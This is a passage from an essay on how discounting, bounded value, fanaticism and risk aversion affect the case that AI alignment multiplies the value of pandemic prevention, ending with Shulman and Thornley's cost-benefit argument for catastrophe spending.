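Governments routinely discount future costs and benefits at a fixed rate per year. At 3% a year, a benefit a thousand years away counts for less than a trillionth of the same benefit today. A million years, each as good as this one, are together worth only about 33 times as much as this year alone.

Discounting removes nearly all the value of the extra length in the planner's example. It leaves the larger population and the better lives, which together make each year after an aligned transition twenty times as good as a year now. In units of one present year,

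value with AI = 8.6 + 0.5 × 20 × 24.7 ≈ 256

where 8.6 is the discounted value of the ten years before the transition, and 24.7 is that of all the years after it at today's quality. The value without AI is 33, so the multiplier is about 8 instead of 50. If the improvement takes until a hundred years from now to arrive, the multiplier is only 1.1. If AI makes the future safer but no better, it is 0.6.

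Combining discounting with a person-affecting view weakens the survival argument further. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the 1,400-year life expectancy in Bostrom's model gives a multiplier of 0.94, down from 14. Doubling the quality of life after the transition raises the multiplier to about 1.5.

Discounting money makes sense because people can invest it, but discounting wellbeing is harder to justify. Barrett and Schmidt report in *Longtermist political philosophy* that most philosophers reject discounting wellbeing, although some allow a small rate. A person's pain isn't milder just because it happens in 2300. The chance that humanity won't exist by then is a reason to give later benefits less weight, but the models already include that risk, so adding a discount rate for it would count it twice.

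### If value has a ceiling

Perhaps the value of a future can only approach some maximum. For example, if the maximum is 10, a future otherwise worth *V* might be worth 10*V*/(*V* + 10). V_0 then falls from 1 to 0.91 and V_A from 100 to 9.1, so the multiplier is 5. Raising the original V_A from 100 to a billion increases the multiplier only to 5.5. The reversal still holds in this case, but the multiplier can no longer become enormous. For someone like Ben, who always expected a vast future, both values are near the maximum and the multiplier stays at about one half.

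If the ceiling applies to everything of value in the universe, what humanity should do depends on what exists elsewhere. Suppose distant civilisations already contribute 1,000 units. By the same formula, humanity's future then adds very little with or without AI, but the multiplier goes back up to 46. It seems strange that the importance of AI to pandemic policy should depend on civilisations we will never encounter.

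A person might instead think that extra years matter less and less within a single life. Bostrom allows for this with a curve from health economics. Applied directly to the two lifespans, the curve makes 1,400 years about 14 times as good as 40, rather than 35 times as good. He also considers a "full cup" view, on which years after about seventy add almost nothing. A 30-year-old who dies in the pandemic would then lose ten certain years and a 50% chance of thirty more. That is an expected loss of 25 years, compared with 40 without AI, so the multiplier is about 0.6. Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks it seems right only because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which aligned AI could cure or relieve. Even now, in a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health.

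### Tiny chances of vast value

Maximising expected value can also mean choosing a tiny chance of a huge benefit over a near-certain smaller one. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, a 2023 report by Laura Duffy, illustrates this with a choice between a 99% chance of saving 10 people and a 1% chance of saving 1,200. The gamble saves 12 people in expectation and the safer option 9.9, so someone who maximises expected value gambles. That person must also gamble on a 1 in 100 billion chance of saving 1.2 trillion people. Philosophers call this *fanaticism*, and many think it shows that something is wrong with maximising expected value.

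The survival argument isn't fanatical in the planner's case, because it rests on a 50% chance of aligned AI. It becomes fanatical for someone who gives lasting safety a 1 in 100,000 chance and relies on the size of the future to outweigh those odds. A person who ignores such small probabilities can still accept the modest form of the argument, but not the huge multipliers.

The chance that a particular gift prevents extinction is usually also tiny, with or without AI. If a donor's money has a 1 in 100 million chance of averting the pandemic, and the donor ignores any chance below 1 in 10 million, the gift has no value by that rule and there is no multiplier to calculate. Yet 100,000 such donors might together have a 1 in 1,000 chance of averting it, which hardly anyone would ignore. This is a serious problem for the rule, because donors who followed it would not give, even though they would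 all prefer the result of everyone giving.

People often defend expected value on the grounds that it gives the best results over many independent gambles. That argument works for a foundation that funds hundreds of clinics, but extinction can happen only once, and there may be only one transition to superintelligence. The better defence is that the alternatives also have implausible consequences. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) argues that the priority of the far future follows from a broad range of moral and decision-theoretic views. In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson finds that anyone who rejects longtermism whatever the facts must accept severe theoretical problems. He thinks critics would do better to dispute the facts, such as whether anyone can predictably benefit vast numbers of future people.

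### Aversion to risk

Rethink Priorities distinguishes three things that a cautious person might want to avoid: the worst possible state of the world, spending money that makes no difference or does harm, and acting when the probabilities are very uncertain. Duffy compared several interventions under each kind of caution. In her results, a score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of good per $1,000, and a negative score means the project is worse than doing nothing. The units differ between columns, so scores are comparable only within a column.

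| Project | No risk aversion | Avoiding the worst | Avoiding no difference or harm | Avoiding uncertain odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risky existential risk project, effects last 10,000–100,000 years | 5 | 4 | −5 | −5 |
| Conservative project, same duration | 4 | 3 | −3 | 4 |
| Risky project, effects last 100–1,000 years | 3 | 2 | −3 | −3 |
| Conservative project, same duration | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
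| Malaria prevention | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The risky projects have more expected value, but the conservative ones are more likely to help and less likely to do harm. Stockpiling masks resembles a conservative project. Research on dangerous viruses resembles a risky one, because a laboratory leak could start the pandemic the research was meant to prevent.

For people who hate to make no difference, longer-lasting effects make these projects look worse. The risky project scores −3 when its effects last for centuries and −5 when they last for tens of thousands of years. In a larger future, a mistake does more harm and a success does more good, and these people give more weight to the harm. So if the prospect of aligned AI made the future a hundred times larger, they would probably be *less* willing to fund the work. Their caution doesn't have to be extreme for them to reject these projects. Someone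 who would need at least a 3% chance of saving 1,000 people to give up saving 10 for certain should, on Duffy's model, fund none of the existential risk projects. Someone without risk aversion would accept any chance above 1%.

*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) argues that this kind of caution conflicts with benevolence, because a benevolent person wants the world to go well, whoever makes it happen. Suppose that a coin toss will decide who is in danger. If you do nothing, ten people die on heads and nobody dies on tails. If you act, nobody dies on heads and nine die on tails. Acting is better, since the chance of deaths is the same and fewer people die. But you would either save ten people or kill nine, and someone sufficiently afraid of doing harm will refuse to act. The paper also shows that when many people reason like this, they can jointly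 bring about a result that is worse by everyone's standards. *Better difference-making views* adds that almost any project might backfire, so this kind of caution tends to favour doing nothing.

Wanting to avoid the worst outcomes is easier to defend, and Duffy finds that the existential risk projects keep much of their value under this attitude. But she counts losing the future among the worst outcomes, and some people fear survival under a hostile AI more. Suppose a cautious person treats a 50% chance of the better outcome, aligned AI, as if it were 25%. If aligned AI is worth 100 units and misaligned AI is worth nothing, averting the pandemic is worth 25 units instead of 50, and the multiplier halves. If misaligned AI is worth −40, averting the pandemic is worth −40 + 0.25 × 140 = −5, although the expected value is still 30. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the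 long-run future*, describes a related argument. Some philosophers hold that we should be cautious on behalf of people whose risk attitudes we don't know. That includes everyone in the future, and because survival carries serious risks for them, preventing extinction would become less desirable.

### The case without a multiplier

Pandemic prevention can be justified without settling these debates in ethics and decision theory. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley show that it passes the cost-benefit test the US government already applies to road safety and pollution.

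They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They calculate a 17% risk over a century, or about 1.85% over a decade, using Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics and his 5% estimate for a full-scale nuclear war. On these figures, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

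Shulman and Thornley then consider measures including vaccines for the most threatening virus families, better protective equipment, wastewater monitoring, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They expect these to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. With 330 million Americans, each with at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in a catastrophe, that saves 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounted at 7% a year, as if all of it came at the end of the decade, it is still $646 billion. About 80% of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans alive today.

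The figure of 0.1 percentage points is their judgement, which they illustrate but don't derive. On their cautious figures, the measures break even if they reduce the risk by about 0.06 points, so the case would fail if the whole risk were smaller than that. But they think 0.5 points is a better estimate, and with a typical value for a life and a discount rate of 3%, that makes the benefits more than 20 times the costs. The case for their pandemic measures doesn't depend on the extreme cases. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 points would be worth up to $32 billion a year, more than the measures cost.

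The prospect of AI can weaken this argument. If there is a 50% chance that misaligned AI kills everyone just after the decade ends, the people saved lose, on average, about half their remaining years. The cautious estimate of the benefit then falls to roughly $323 billion, which is less than the cost. With a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, however, the benefit is still about four times the cost.

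Shulman and Thornley see a further advantage in leaving future generations out. If their never existing would be an overwhelming loss, a government should accept extreme sacrifices now for minute reductions in risk, but voters would vote out a government that did this. They think a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist policy would, because it would already fund most of the best measures and further spending would have diminishing returns. The cost-benefit policy would also give nuclear war more attention, since a nuclear war is much more likely to kill billions of people than to end humanity's future.

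The main gap is in projects that do little for people alive today, such as refuges where a few survivors could wait out a plague and then rebuild. The size of the future does matter for these projects, and Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to persuade their fellow citizens to pay for them. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.
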